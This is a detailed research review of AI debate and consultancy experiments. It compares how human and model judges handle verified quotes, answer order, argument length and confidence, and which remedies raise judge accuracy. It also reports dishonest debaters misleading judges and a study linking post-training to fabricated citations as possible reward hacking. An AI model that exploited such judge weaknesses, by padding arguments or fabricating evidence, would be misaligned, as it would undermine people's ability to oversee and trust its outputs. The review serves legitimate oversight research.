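The model recovered about 62%. People did better in every case except the last, where their baseline was unusually high and their ceiling was perfect. So people probably made somewhat better use of the debates, but these data don't show how much better.

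The raw accuracies are less doubtful. With 47 questions, the model's score has a standard error of about six points, so a 12-point gap on this set alone would be only moderately strong evidence. But the model recovered a similar share of its gap on the larger set of 400 questions, and people scored at least 86% in every experiment with GPT-4 debaters. Both patterns are unlikely to be due to chance. However, each person read a newly generated transcript, so the people and the model judged the same questions and debaters but may have read different text.

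The gap is also between carefully prepared people and a model that had only a prompt. The judges had two weeks of practice, and the weakest had left. Across the whole project, annotators spent more than a thousand hours on 6,476 judgements, or over nine minutes on each. The researchers refined GPT-4-Turbo's instructions over several rounds, but it saw no example debates in the main experiment. In a separate test, four solved examples raised its accuracy by about six points, half of the raw gap. An average person recruited without any filtering might also score below 88%.

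People and the model differed most in consultancy. A single consultant raised the model's accuracy by six points over its naive baseline and people's by 18. At 54%, the model did barely better than a judge who believes every consultant. People were still much easier to mislead with a consultant than with a debate, but they often caught a consultant who was defending the wrong answer. As a result, adding an opponent raised the model's accuracy by about 22 points and people's by only ten. An opponent seems to provide scepticism that GPT-4-Turbo lacked and people partly had already.

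Debate beats consultancy for both human and model judges, so a study that used models in place of people would have got the direction right. But it would have overestimated the advantage for people by more than a factor of two.

A model judge can also be a poor guide to which debaters people will find convincing. In a further experiment with 32 questions, Khan and colleagues had people judge debates between weaker models, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo. People were less accurate with these debaters than with GPT-4, but about equally accurate with both, although model judges had rated Claude 2.1 as far more persuasive than GPT-3.5-Turbo. Khan and colleagues conclude that people and language models differ in what persuades them.

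### Where people went wrong

Human judges gave 161 wrong verdicts in the main test. For each one, Khan and colleagues read the transcript, the judge's explanation and the relevant parts of the story, then labelled what had contributed to the mistake. Michael and colleagues had done the same for debates and consultancies with human debaters and consultants. A verdict can have several labels, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

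| Contributing error | Debates, Khan and colleagues | Debates, Michael and colleagues | Consultancies, Khan and colleagues | Consultancies, Michael and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest side used evidence poorly | 67% | 46% | 13% | 20% |
| Honest side did not answer its opponent | 26% | 21% | – | 0% |
| Judge missed a clear argument or key evidence | 25% | 38% | 11% | 20% |
| Judge followed a mistaken intuition | 5% | 29% | 3% | 24% |
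| Judge could not extract key evidence from a dishonest consultant | – | – | 74% | 52% |

Michael and colleagues calculated their percentages from only about 25 wrong verdicts per protocol, so a single verdict changes a percentage by about four points. Khan and colleagues had wrong verdicts in roughly 60 debates and 100 consultancies. The two teams also defined their categories slightly differently.

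When judges got a debate wrong, it was usually because of mistakes by the honest debater, the one defending the right answer. Often the honest debater did not quote a line from the story that would have settled the question or exposed the opponent's claim. In other cases it repeated a quotation from an earlier round when it could have introduced a new one. In about a quarter of the debates that judges got wrong, the right answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations.

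The quote tool doesn't protect against this kind of failure, because it checks only what a debater chooses to quote. Good evidence matters even more because people depended on it heavily. Of the 16 judges who answered a feedback survey, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations when deciding. This fits Parrish and colleagues' earlier finding that snippets helped people but arguments did not.

Judges' own mistakes were less common. Besides inattention and mistaken intuitions, Khan and colleagues recorded a few cases of invalid logic and a few in which the judge clicked the wrong answer by accident. Together, these mistakes account for at most 36% of the wrong verdicts in debates. People misjudged 12% of debates, so a judge who made none of these mistakes would have gained at most about four percentage points, scoring around 92%, and any further improvement depended on better debaters.

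Michael and colleagues found more judge errors than Khan and colleagues, partly because their format let judges end a debate early. In a quarter of the debates that judges got wrong, the judge had ended the session after one round, before either side could reply to the other. Khan and colleagues prevented this by fixing the number of rounds at three.

In consultancies, the main problem was evidence that never came up. The judge could ask for contrary evidence, but if none appeared, it was hard to tell whether the consultant was hiding it or there was none. In a further 14% of the wrong consultancies, the judge sided with the consultant even though the consultant had offered no plausible evidence.

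Khan and colleagues did not publish a similar table for their model judges. They list several biases, such as a preference for longer arguments, but do not trace individual wrong verdicts to a cause. The human results allow a rough estimate. At least 64% of the human errors in debates, or about eight of the 12 points, had no label that blamed the judge. If weak debating also caused eight of GPT-4-Turbo's 24 points of error, the remaining 16 were its own mistakes, about four times as many as people made. This assumes that the model would misjudge debates too poor for a person to judge correctly equally often, which nobody has checked.

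The closest direct evidence is Kenton and colleagues' review of failed debates, which also suggests that the failures came from the judge rather than the debaters. But those debates were about logic puzzles with nothing hidden from the judge, so they cannot show whether a model judge misjudges debates about stories because it reasons badly or because it misreads the quotations.

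## Do model judges give verified quotes their proper weight?

Model judges can make good use of verified quotes, but they need explicit instructions to distrust unverified ones. It is also unclear how much they are influenced by a verified quote's content and how much by the mark showing that it was verified. In one experiment by Khan and colleagues, a GPT-4-Turbo judge was most accurate when the debaters gave it only quotations. But with an early version of its instructions, their judge accepted unverified quotes as readily as verified ones.

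### How much a quotation should count

Take the invented story of Marrow, the pilot who refuses to land. The debater with the wrong answer, that she has lost her nerve, quotes her words "My hands won't do it", and the quote tool marks them as verified. How far this should move a judge depends on how much easier such a line would be to find if the answer were right than if it were wrong. In odds:

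$$
\frac{P(\text{right} \mid \text{quote})}{P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{quote})} = \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} \times \frac{P(\text{quote} \mid \text{right})}{P(\text{quote} \mid \text{wrong})}
$$

Suppose a debater could find a line like this in 80% of stories where the pilot has lost her nerve and in 40% of stories where she hasn't. The second figure is high because the debater can search the whole story for anything that fits. The last fraction is then 2, and a judge who started at 50% should move to 67%. If the same line were unverified, the debater could have invented it whether or not the answer was right, so the fraction would be close to 1 and the judge should stay near 50%.

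The opponent then quotes "She had rehearsed the lie all morning", which is also verified. If a debater could find a line like that in 5% of stories where the pilot has lost her nerve and in 40% of stories where she hasn't, the odds in favour of the wrong answer fall from 2:1 to 1:4, a probability of 20%.

A judge can go wrong by giving an unverified quote as much weight as a verified one, or by treating the verified mark as a sign that the answer is right. A judge that avoids the first mistake may still make the second.

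### Quotes alone beat quotes with argument

Khan and colleagues ran debates and consultancies in three versions. The debaters or consultants could only present quotations in the first, could only argue in their own words in the second, and could do both in the third, as in the main experiment. GPT-4-Turbo argued and judged throughout, and best-of-16 sampling selected the turns.

The judge was most accurate with quotations alone, less accurate with quotations and argument together, and least accurate with argument alone. Khan and colleagues describe accuracy with quotations alone as much higher than with both together. The combined version used the same format, debaters and judge as the main experiment, where the judge scored about 76% with a debate and 92.5% with the full story, so quotations alone probably closed a good part of that gap.

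The low score for argument alone makes sense, because without quotations a debater can freely invent a plot. This suggests that much of the judge's gain from debate came from the verified text.

More surprisingly, the judge did better when the researchers took the argument away. Khan and colleagues conclude that any free prose helps the side with the wrong answer. Prose lets that side say anything, while quotations limit it to lines from the story, and most stories contain more lines that fit the right answer. After the quotation about the rehearsed lie, the debater defending the "lost nerve" answer could reply that the lie concerned Marrow's licence, not her hands. The tool cannot check that reply, which undoes the other side's best evidence.

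Another possible explanation is that the judge saw more evidence as well as less prose, since debaters who could only quote had room for more of the story if the word limits stayed the same. Draft selection also changes, because the preference model has to choose among 16 sets of quotations and can no longer pick a draft for its rhetoric. Deleting everything outside the verified quotes in finished debates would isolate the effect of prose, because the evidence would stay the same.

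The result is more convincing because one known effect should have worked against it. Models defending a falsehood can hardly concede when they can only quote, so if concessions raised accuracy, they should have done so mainly in the versions with prose.

The result also adds to the doubts about how much rebuttal helps a judge, since debaters who can only quote can at best answer one quotation with another. In a later study, two separate one-sided cases helped a judge nearly as much as a debate did, which supports the same doubts.

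Fluent prose can mislead judges in other settings too. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) gave model judges answers to factual and mathematical questions, with or without the reasoning behind them. Weak judges often accepted wrong answers that came with fluent reasoning. Strong judges found the reasoning somewhat useful, but reasoning that only looked good also misled them. The judges saw no opposing case or verified quotes, so they were closer to judges in a consultancy without a quote tool.

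Khan and colleagues still kept the prose in their main experiments, because it is easier for people to read and closer to how people use language models. Quotations alone would also fail on some questions, because someone has to explain the inferences that lead from the text to the answer. When they labelled the causes of human judges' mistakes, they found that in 14% of the misjudged debates the right answer required large inferences or guesses beyond the text.

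### When judges believed unverified quotes

Khan and colleagues list four biases in their model judges. One is that the judges sometimes believed unverified quotes despite instructions not to. The researchers call this *sycophancy*, a word that more often describes a model agreeing with its user.

They changed the judge's prompt to correct this. The final version explains the marks and, just before the verdict, repeats that the judge should not trust unverified quotes. It also asks the judge to reason in two steps, first considering whether the verified quotes give it reason to trust each debater.

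Khan and colleagues measured the effect of marking one debater's verified quotes as unverified in transcripts from 150 questions, without changing the words. In other copies of the transcripts, they removed the quote tags altogether.

| Change to the transcript | Accuracy with the early prompt | Accuracy with the stricter prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Right debater's quotes relabelled as unverified | About the same as with other changes | Low |
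| Wrong debater's quotes relabelled as unverified | About the same as with other changes | High |

This is good evidence that the stricter prompt worked, because only the label differed between versions of the same debate. With 150 questions and an accuracy around 75%, the standard error is about 3.5 points, so a clear difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But Khan and colleagues changed the description of the marks and the reasoning steps together, so we can't tell from this test which change mattered.

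The relabelling test supports only the claim that, under the early prompt, marking quotes as verified made no difference. The researchers have also summarised the problem more strongly, writing that judges tended to ignore verified quotes relative to unverified ones, which could suggest that judges preferred the unverified quotes.

In the main experiment, any remaining trust in unverified quotes probably did little damage because the GPT-4-Turbo debaters used mostly verified quotes. Such trust would matter more with debaters that misquote often or have learned that a particular judge doesn't check quotes.

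A strict judge has the opposite weakness. All the relabelled quotes were genuine, so the low accuracy in the first row of the table comes from the judge disregarding true evidence because of its label. The judge's instructions require this, but in a real debate it would penalise an honest debater who had copied a line carelessly. Such cases seem to have been rare. Khan and colleagues reviewed the human judges' mistakes and found that an honest debater's unverified quotes contributed to none of the misjudged debates and to 3% of the misjudged consultancies.

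### Better evidence, or the look of it?

Khan and colleagues compared transcripts from a tournament of 20 debaters built from GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-3.5-Turbo and two versions of Claude. Within each model family, debaters that won more often used more verified quotes and tended to use longer ones, while weaker debaters more often repeated quotes or made them up.

Khan and colleagues counted a quotation as fabricated if it was longer than seven words and shared no sequence of words with the story, which separates invented quotes from carelessly copied ones. GPT-4-Turbo fabricated less than the Claude models or GPT-3.5-Turbo. Most of its quotes were verified, and the researchers think this is probably one reason it won more.

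The two methods that made debaters more persuasive also increased the number of verified quotes. In *critique-and-refinement*, another model criticises a draft and the debater rewrites it. The critic could read the story, and its tasks included checking that quotations matched the text, so an increase was to be expected. In best-of-N sampling, which the main experiment used with 16 drafts, a preference model chose among the drafts. It could see the marks but not the story, so either the marks or the quoted words could have led it to choose drafts with more verified quotes.

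Longer verbatim quotes may win because they are better evidence, since they include more context and make it harder to change a sentence's meaning by trimming it. Or they may win because the judge rewards a case that looks well documented, whatever the quotes contain.

Several findings suggest that appearance is not the whole explanation. The Claude models used the most quotations, though shorter ones, and still ranked below GPT-4-Turbo overall, so using many quotations was not enough to win. In the main experiment, two copies of the same model wrote the cases, which should therefore have looked much alike, yet the judge picked the right one about three times in four. It did even better when it saw only the quotations and had little but their content to go on.

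This does not settle the matter, because the side that looks better supported may also be the correct one. More of the story supports the right answer, so the debater defending it may find more passages to quote, or longer ones. A judge that only counted verified words would then beat chance without understanding any of them. Existing transcripts could be used to test this by comparing the judge's accuracy with that of a simple rule, "choose the side with more verified words". If the rule scored close to 76%, the judge's own score would be much less impressive.

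A more direct test would replace one debater's quotations with equally long sentences from the same story that are irrelevant to the question. The tool would correctly mark these as verified too. The table shows how two kinds of judge should respond to each version.

| One side's quotations | Judge that weighs the content of verified quotes | Judge that follows the mark |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant and verified | Favours that side more | Favours that side more |
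| Relevant, relabelled as unverified | Gives them little weight | Gives them little weight |
| Irrelevant but verified | Gives them little weight | Favours that side more |

The two judges differ only in the last row. Khan and colleagues' relabelling test compares the first two rows, so a judge that blindly followed the marks would pass it. The replacement test would work best in debates that contain only quotations, because arguments written about the original passage would reveal that it had been replaced.

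### References that nobody has checked

Other researchers have tested whether references sway language models when no tool checks them. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) uses the term *authority bias* for the risk that authoritative references influence a model judge, and tests for it with book citations, website references and quotations from famous people. Debaters in the hidden-text experiments can gain little by citing outside authorities, but a quotation with an official-looking mark could influence a judge in a similar way.

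*Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, RN and Kumar, 2026), the largest of the recent experiments, used 220,564 prompts on general knowledge, science, law and medicine to test seven models. It compared prompts that paired a true or false claim with a real or fabricated citation to prompts that had no citation. Both real and fabricated citations increased hallucination, meaning false or unsupported output. The prestige of the supposed publication made almost no difference, so the models seem to have reacted more to the presence of a reference than to its apparent quality.

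The effect was strongest when a fabricated citation accompanied a true claim, adding 3 to 22 percentage points. Simple deference to citations would not produce this pattern, because a model that believed every cited claim would be right about the true ones. The models in this benchmark were also answering prompts themselves, with no opposing debater and no tool to check which citations were real, so the results show the problem a quote tool is supposed to solve.

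A model judge could try to check quotations itself, but a program that compares strings is a far safer way to establish that a quotation exists. *GhostCite* (2026) asked 13 models to sort 100 bibliographic entries, half of them valid, with online search available. On average, they sorted 38% correctly, although guessing would yield 50%. The best model reached 56%, but only by calling nearly everything fake, which caught all 50 invalid entries but also rejected 88% of the valid ones. Scores below chance on such a simple task may partly reflect difficulty with the search or the instructions.

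If a judge rewards references without checking them, training can produce models that exploit this. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) built a preference model that used only surface features of citations, with no information about whether the citations existed. It preferred the output of models after post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant, 86% of the time. Naboulsi then held the number of citations fixed and found that the preference model had been rewarding quantity. The same post-training had raised the rate of fabricated citations from 4.8% to 56.7%.

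Naboulsi's experiment shows what a judge that counted citations would favour. It doesn't show that real model judges count them, because Naboulsi built this evaluator to be naive. It also doesn't show that rewarding citation counts caused the fabrication, and Naboulsi says ordinary instruction-following could explain the results. In a debate, the quote tool would expose the fabricated quotations, but a debater could still pad its case with genuine, irrelevant ones within the word limit.

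### Trusting the check too much

Judges much newer than GPT-4-Turbo can also rely too heavily on a check. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested this with internet standards, which the Internet Engineering Task Force publishes as numbered documents. Newer standards often replace older ones, so an answer can cite a document that was no longer in force on the date in question. The judge had to catch such answers. It saw the titles, dates and summaries of the old and new documents, but the researchers had removed any sentence that mentioned the replacement.

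In some versions, the judge also saw a line from a record of replacements. When the record was correct, the judges caught nearly every outdated citation. The researchers then deleted half of the 48 replacements from the record, so that it listed 24 outdated documents as still in force. Every judge caught fewer of these 24 with the record than without it:

| Judge | Caught from the documents alone | Caught with the incomplete record |
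|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 of 24 | 1 of 24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

Unlike in the story debates, nobody argued for either side, and the judge had the relevant evidence. The record was also wrong about the 24 documents, while a verified mark is always correct about the words it covers. But Shah and colleagues also tried a version in which the line stated only that no replacement was recorded, which was true, and the judges still caught fewer. Verified quotes carry a similar risk, that a judge will read more into a true but narrow statement than it supports.

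When the researchers warned that the record was incomplete, or labelled the line as an unverified note, Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Claude recovered most of the catches they had lost. Claude had fewer to recover, and its improvement was not statistically significant. Gemma recovered at most five of its 13 lost catches. As the judges returned to relying on the documents, they also began rejecting some correct answers again. Every standard they wrongly called replaced had nearly the same title as the newer one.

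Some of the apparent deference may come from the reply format. In an exploratory version, the researchers let the judge report that the record conflicted with the evidence. Gemini did so for 14 of the 24 outdated citations, while the other judges rarely or never did. Gemini had evidently noticed many of the conflicts but followed the record when it had no obvious way to report them. A debate judge that must answer "A" or "B" is even less able to express such doubt.

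Both studies found that wording can change how much weight a judge gives to a mark. Khan and colleagues needed their judge to rely on the mark more, while Shah and colleagues needed theirs to rely on the record less. But instructions don't always work. Shah and colleagues cite an experiment by Kapetanovic and colleagues (2026) in which judges drifted towards earlier scores they had seen, even after being told to disregard them. They also cite Lee and colleagues (2026), whose judges often ignored a wrong reference answer, so models do not follow every signal they receive. Better reasoning may not fully solve the problem either. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Wang and colleagues, which found that large reasoning models are still susceptible to judging biases.

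*Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) separates checking that a source exists from deciding whether it supports the claim that cites it, and reports that model judges disagree on the second question. A majority vote does not solve the problem, because each model has its own threshold for what counts as support and none of the thresholds is calibrated against known correct answers.

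### What people say they rely on

Khan and colleagues surveyed their human judges after the fourth of ten experiments with people, before the main test. Of the 16 who answered, 81% said they relied mostly on quotes, none said they usually made up their minds after the first round, and 44% thought debates with more than three rounds would be useful.

This evidence is self-reported, and people may not know what persuaded them. A judge could believe the quotations were decisive when the surrounding argument had determined how the judge read them. None of the ten experiments tested this by removing the quotations or the prose, as the researchers did with GPT-4-Turbo. None relabelled verified quotes for human judges either, so it is unknown how much less people trusted a line highlighted in yellow than one in green.

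The closest evidence comes from Parrish and colleagues, who found that arguments added nothing for people who already had quotations. GPT-4-Turbo, by contrast, did worse with arguments. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the people in Parrish and colleagues' study could search the story themselves and catch some fabrications.

People's mistakes give the survey some support. The main cause of misjudged debates was the honest debater's poor choice of quotations, as one would expect if people based their verdicts on the quotations. But Khan and colleagues did not label the debates that people judged correctly. If honest debaters quoted just as poorly in many of those, poor quotations would explain much less of the error.

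## Do answer order and length sway the judge, and can this be corrected?

Model judges tend to favour longer arguments and answers in a particular position. Khan and colleagues list both among their judges' four biases, alongside overconfidence and trust in unverified quotes. Experimenters can keep answer order from distorting an average score, but this doesn't make individual verdicts more reliable. Other methods improve individual verdicts, though not for every judge.

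### What swapping the answers corrects

*Positional bias* is a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears. To detect it, experimenters show the judge each debate twice, once with the right answer as A and once with it as B. Suppose a judge reads 100 debates this way, with these invented results:

| Verdicts in the two orders | Debates | Correct when the right answer is A | Correct when the right answer is B |
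|---|---|---|---|
| Right both times | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| Wrong both times | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Chose A both times | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Chose B both times | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 100 | 84 | 68 |

This judge scores 84% when the right answer comes first and 68% when it comes second. Averaging the two gives 76%, which removes the advantage of coming first. But swapping the answers changed the judge's verdict in 24 debates, so it was right once and wrong once on each, no better than chance, whatever the debaters wrote. On the other 76 debates, it was right 64 times, or 84%.

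Answer order can sway a judge even when its scores are equal in both orders. If the judge had chosen A both times in 12 debates and B both times in another 12, it would have scored 76% in each order and still reversed itself 24 times. Experimenters therefore need to count reversals as well as compare the two scores.

Khan and colleagues designed their debates so that a program could swap the debaters' positions. The debaters' prompts never mentioned A, B or the opponent's name, so the arguments made sense in either position. Human judges in interactive debates often addressed the debaters by name or letter, so each order needed a new debate.

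### Which judges are most affected?

On the 47 questions from the human experiment, GPT-3.5-Turbo had the largest positional bias under every protocol. Khan and colleagues suggest that less capable models may be guessing when they cannot weigh the arguments. They also tried GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without chat-assistant training, and it chose A every time. A judge that always chooses A scores exactly 50% when its scores are averaged over both answer orders.

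GPT-4-Turbo was less biased, but its confidence did not reliably show when answer order had decided the verdict. The researchers calculated this confidence from the probabilities the model gave to the letters A and B, and expected it to be near 50% whenever swapping the answers reversed the verdict. It was lower on average in those cases, but stayed above 98% in a quarter of them.

Khan and colleagues call people's positional bias minimal in their chart caption, in contrast to that of the models. In the accompanying text, they say that people's bias is similar to GPT-4-Turbo's and is higher when people see only the question and answers, without a transcript. Both can be true if GPT-4-Turbo's bias was also small. In both descriptions, GPT-3.5-Turbo was the most biased and people were more biased without a transcript. The chart therefore supports the claim that people were less biased than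 GPT-3.5-Turbo, but not that they were less biased than GPT-4-Turbo.

The human figure is also less precise. People never read the same transcript in both orders, so estimating their bias requires comparing different transcripts. There were about 240 human judgements per protocol. If accuracy were 88% and half of the judgements had the right answer first, the difference in accuracy between the two halves would have a standard error of about four percentage points, so a small bias could easily go unnoticed.

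People's larger bias without a transcript may come partly from the answer form, which did not allow a confidence of exactly 50%. Judges who had no idea which answer was right therefore had to favour one, and some may have favoured the first.

### Is judging both orders worth the cost?

Khan and colleagues recommend judging every debate in both orders. Kenton and colleagues tried this and found no significant change in average accuracy and only slightly less variance, even though their judges often favoured one position. The judges did so more in debate than in the other protocols.

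According to Kenton and colleagues, who cite private communication, the right answer always came first when Khan and colleagues judged in only one order. In the invented example, that would give a score of 84%, compared with an average of 76% over both orders. Kenton and colleagues instead chose the first answer at random, which already gives about 76% on average, so judging both orders had no consistent bias to remove.

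The same example shows why the variance falls only a little. With 100 debates in random order, an accuracy of 76% has a standard error of 4.3 points. Judging each debate in both orders reduces this to 3.5 points, because chance no longer decides which way the 24 reversals count. Using the extra 100 verdicts on new questions would reduce it to 3.0 points. (Kenton and colleagues generated new debates for the reversed order, so their own figures would differ somewhat.)

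New questions therefore give a more precise average for the same number of verdicts, if there are enough questions and the debates take little compute to produce. In the main experiment by Khan and colleagues, each turn required 48 drafts, so a second verdict on an existing debate took far less compute than a new debate.

Judging both orders is more useful than randomizing the order when individual verdicts matter, such as when a developer wants to use them as training labels. The developer can discard verdicts that reverse when the answers are swapped, which random ordering would not identify. In the example, this would leave 76 verdicts with an accuracy of 84%.

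### Longer arguments

Khan and colleagues noticed the judge's preference for longer arguments when they tested critique-and-refinement. The rewritten arguments won more often, but they were also much longer, so it was unclear whether they were better.

The researchers ran a tournament on 291 questions with six debaters, which were Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo each told to write arguments of 100, 200 or 300 words. GPT-4-Turbo judged. The debaters' *Elo ratings*, a measure of skill based on wins and losses, rose markedly with argument length.

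Khan and colleagues interpret this as a preference for long arguments over shorter, more truthful ones. The tournament alone does not establish that, because a debater with 300 words can quote more of the story and answer more objections, so a careful judge might also prefer the longer argument. The ratings are based on who won and don't measure whether the winner was right. A better test would pad one side's argument without adding evidence and measure whether the judge's accuracy fell.

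Length seems to have had little effect on people's accuracy. In one of their smaller human experiments, Khan and colleagues compared arguments of 80 to 110 words with arguments of 300 to 350 words. Accuracy ranged only from 86% to 92% across the whole series of experiments, so tripling the length cannot have made a large difference. In an earlier feedback survey, 56% of judges said longer arguments were easier to judge and 38% said length made no difference.

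The main experiment used word limits to counter this preference, though they still allowed one argument to be twice as long as another. If too few drafts met the limits, a program cut off those that were too long. GPT-4-Turbo mostly stayed close to its target of 100 words, so two copies of it would usually write similar amounts. Claude 2.1 was less consistent and sometimes overshot by 70 words, which makes length a bigger concern when different models debate each other. Kenton and colleagues relied only on an instruction to control length.

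Longer transcripts could also have made debate look better than consultancy. Khan and colleagues checked this in a human experiment with 16 questions, their first to allow consultants twice as many words per turn as debaters, and debate still did better.

### The advantage of speaking second

Khan and colleagues ran *simultaneous* debates, in which both sides write at once. In a *sequential* debate, the second speaker reads the first speaker's argument before replying. The second speaker gets an extra chance to attack and has the last word.

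*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) compared the two formats on 145 questions of morality and opinion. The debaters were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The judge was Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller Anthropic model. The experiment used no hidden texts or verified quotes, and it could not measure accuracy because the questions had no agreed answers.

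Each of the six pairs of models held 290 sequential debates, two per question, with each model opening once on each question. If speaking order made no difference, the second speaker would win about 145 of them, and 162 or more wins (about 56%) would be statistically significant. In five of the six pairings, the second speaker won far more debates than chance would explain. The exception was o3 against Gemini, the most one-sided pairing, where o3 won 76% of the debates, so speaking order could affect fewer results.

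Carro and colleagues attribute the second speaker's advantage to a bias in the judge, but the second speaker may have made the better case because it had more to respond to. How the first speaker chose its side may also explain the advantage. It chose after reading a description of a judge who would probably disagree with the model's own beliefs, and the models often switched sides to suit this judge. But the real judge had no such persona and had instructions to be objective.

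The first speaker may therefore often have picked the side that Claude 3.5 Haiku found less convincing, leaving the more convincing one to its opponent. Haiku did seem to have settled views, since on average 86% of its verdicts on a question in the sequential debates favoured the same side. Letting each model open once means that both models speak first equally often, but the first speaker still chooses its side. Assigning sides at random would separate the effect of speaking order from the effect of the side argued.

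Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference in judge accuracy between sequential and simultaneous debates. This result does not rule out an advantage for the second speaker. If the debater with the right answer speaks second half the time, such an advantage would raise accuracy in those debates and lower it in the rest, so the average would barely change.

Experimenters cannot correct for speaking order by swapping the arguments afterwards, because the second speaker's text replies to the first speaker's. They can avoid the problem by using simultaneous turns.

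The simultaneous debates in Carro and colleagues' study also put an upper limit on ordinary positional bias in this newer judge. Haiku judged 12 debates on each question in both orders, giving 24 verdicts. On average, 84.5% of the verdicts favoured the same side, which leaves about 3.7 for the other. A debate whose verdict reverses when the order is swapped adds one verdict to each side, so swapping can have reversed at most 3.7 of the 12 debates on average, or 31%. The real share is probably lower, since the debaters also varied. The 24 verdicts were not unanimous on any question, even one-sided ones such as whether a personal trainer should claim certifications they don't have.

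### How much is a judge's confidence worth?

A judge is well *calibrated* if about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. An *overconfident* judge is right less often than its confidence implies, and an *underconfident* one is right more often. Khan and colleagues found that, when judging debates, people were underconfident and GPT-4-Turbo was overconfident.

They also measured people's calibration with the *Brier score*, which for each verdict is

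$$
(p - o)^2
$$

where *p* is the probability the judge gave to an answer and *o* is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. A judge who gives 75% to the right answer scores 0.06, while one who gives 75% to the wrong answer scores 0.56. People had lower scores with debate than with consultancy.

People could also choose which of their verdicts to trust. When Khan and colleagues discarded judgements of finished debates with a confidence below 75%, they kept 65% of the questions and accuracy rose to 94%. Since overall accuracy was 88%, the discarded judgements must have been right about 77% of the time:

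$$
\frac{88 - 0.65 \times 94}{0.35} \approx 77
$$

Judges gave those answers at most 70% confidence, so the judges were more reliable than they thought. Part of the underconfidence at the top of the scale comes from the answer form, which capped confidence at 95%.

The human judges had also practised estimating their confidence. During training, Khan and colleagues showed them a score that rewarded accurate confidence, but many judges concluded that they should always enter the maximum. The researchers then replaced the score with the estimation exercise. GPT-4-Turbo had no comparable practice, and its confidence was taken directly from its probabilities, not stated in words.

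For GPT-4-Turbo, debate was more accurate than consultancy at every confidence threshold, as it was for people. But even its most confident verdicts on consultancies were not very accurate. Khan and colleagues blame overconfidence, but overconfidence alone would be fairly easy to correct. If verdicts at 98% confidence were right 80% of the time and those at 90% were right 65% of the time, a developer could relabel them as 80% and 65%. The harder problem is that the model's confidence does not separate its right verdicts from its wrong ones well enough. Relabelling would not help with a judge that is 98% sure of answer A and is still 98% sure of A after the two answers are swapped.

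GPT-4-Turbo was better calibrated on interactive debates. Khan and colleagues think this is probably because it could read the human judge's messages to the debaters, which may have hinted at the answer the person favoured.

### Which remedies raise accuracy?

| Remedy | Judge | Effect on accuracy in debate | Requires known right answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging both orders instead of a random one | Kenton and colleagues' models | No significant change | No |
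| Majority of three verdicts | GPT-4-Turbo | About 4 points higher | No |
| Pooling several judges | People | From 88% to 95–98% | No |
| Two to four solved examples | GPT-4-Turbo | Up to 6 points higher | Yes |
| Solved examples | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Lower | Yes |
| Six solved examples | Kenton and colleagues' models | No significant change | Yes |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Higher | Yes |
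| Fine-tuning on human reasoning | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Lower | No |

The table omits word limits because neither study measured their effect on accuracy. Word limits make comparisons fairer, which is useful even if the judge's accuracy doesn't improve.

Voting helped people more than it helped GPT-4-Turbo, and the arithmetic suggests why. If three judges are each right with probability *p* and make mistakes independently, their majority is right with probability

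$$
p^3 + 3p^2(1 - p)
$$

For a judge with an accuracy of 76%, this gives about 85%, a gain of nine points. GPT-4-Turbo gained only about four, so its repeated verdicts must have shared many of the same mistakes. This is expected, since the votes came from one model reading one transcript, with some randomness in its replies. Voting also cannot remove positional bias if the answers stay in the same order and every vote favours the same position.

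For people who are each 88% accurate, the formula gives 96% accuracy with three judges. The measured results were similar. Khan and colleagues had four to eight judgements per question under each protocol and tried several ways of combining them. The best methods gave more weight to confident judges and reached 95% to 98%, a difference of only one or two questions out of 47.

People's mistakes were therefore closer to independent. This may be because each person read a newly generated debate, rather than because people differ from each other more than a model's repeated verdicts do. If the honest debater missed the best quotation in one debate, it might have found it in another. Khan and colleagues leave open whether pooling verdicts corrected the judges' mistakes or the debaters'. Giving GPT-4-Turbo several new debates on each question, instead of several attempts at the same one, would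 show whether a model judge could gain as much from pooling.

Pooling human judgements is also expensive. At just over nine minutes per judgement and $35 an hour, six judges cost about $32 per question. Pooling three GPT-4-Turbo verdicts costs much less, but reaches only about 80% accuracy, still below that of a single trained person.

Khan and colleagues took their solved examples from Michael and colleagues' human debates and balanced the positions of the right answers so that the judge would not learn to prefer A or B. Accuracy levelled off or fell beyond four examples. Debates that human judges had got wrong worked no better as examples, and GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy dropped with more than four of them. GPT-3.5-Turbo became less accurate as the number of examples grew, perhaps because it could not use such a long prompt well.

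Before fine-tuning GPT-3.5-Turbo, Khan and colleagues removed the human judge's last message from each transcript, because it often revealed which answer the judge was leaning toward. A model trained with those messages could have learned to copy the judge's opinion instead of judging the debate.

Khan and colleagues suggest that training on human judges' written reasoning lowered accuracy because language models have difficulty with deliberation, and imitating people's explanations keeps them from learning a method that suits them better. The explanations may also have been poor training material. A short explanation can omit something the person noticed in the transcript, and a model trained on it would learn only the wording. The experiment used a single weak model, so a stronger judge might learn more from human reasoning.

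Solved examples and fine-tuning on correct answers also require someone to know the right answers already, and nobody knows them for the questions debate is meant to settle. Developers would have to train the judge on easier questions and hope that the skill carries over. Khan and colleagues trained their human judges this way. Transfer was easier for their model judges because the examples and training data came from debates about the same kind of story as the test.

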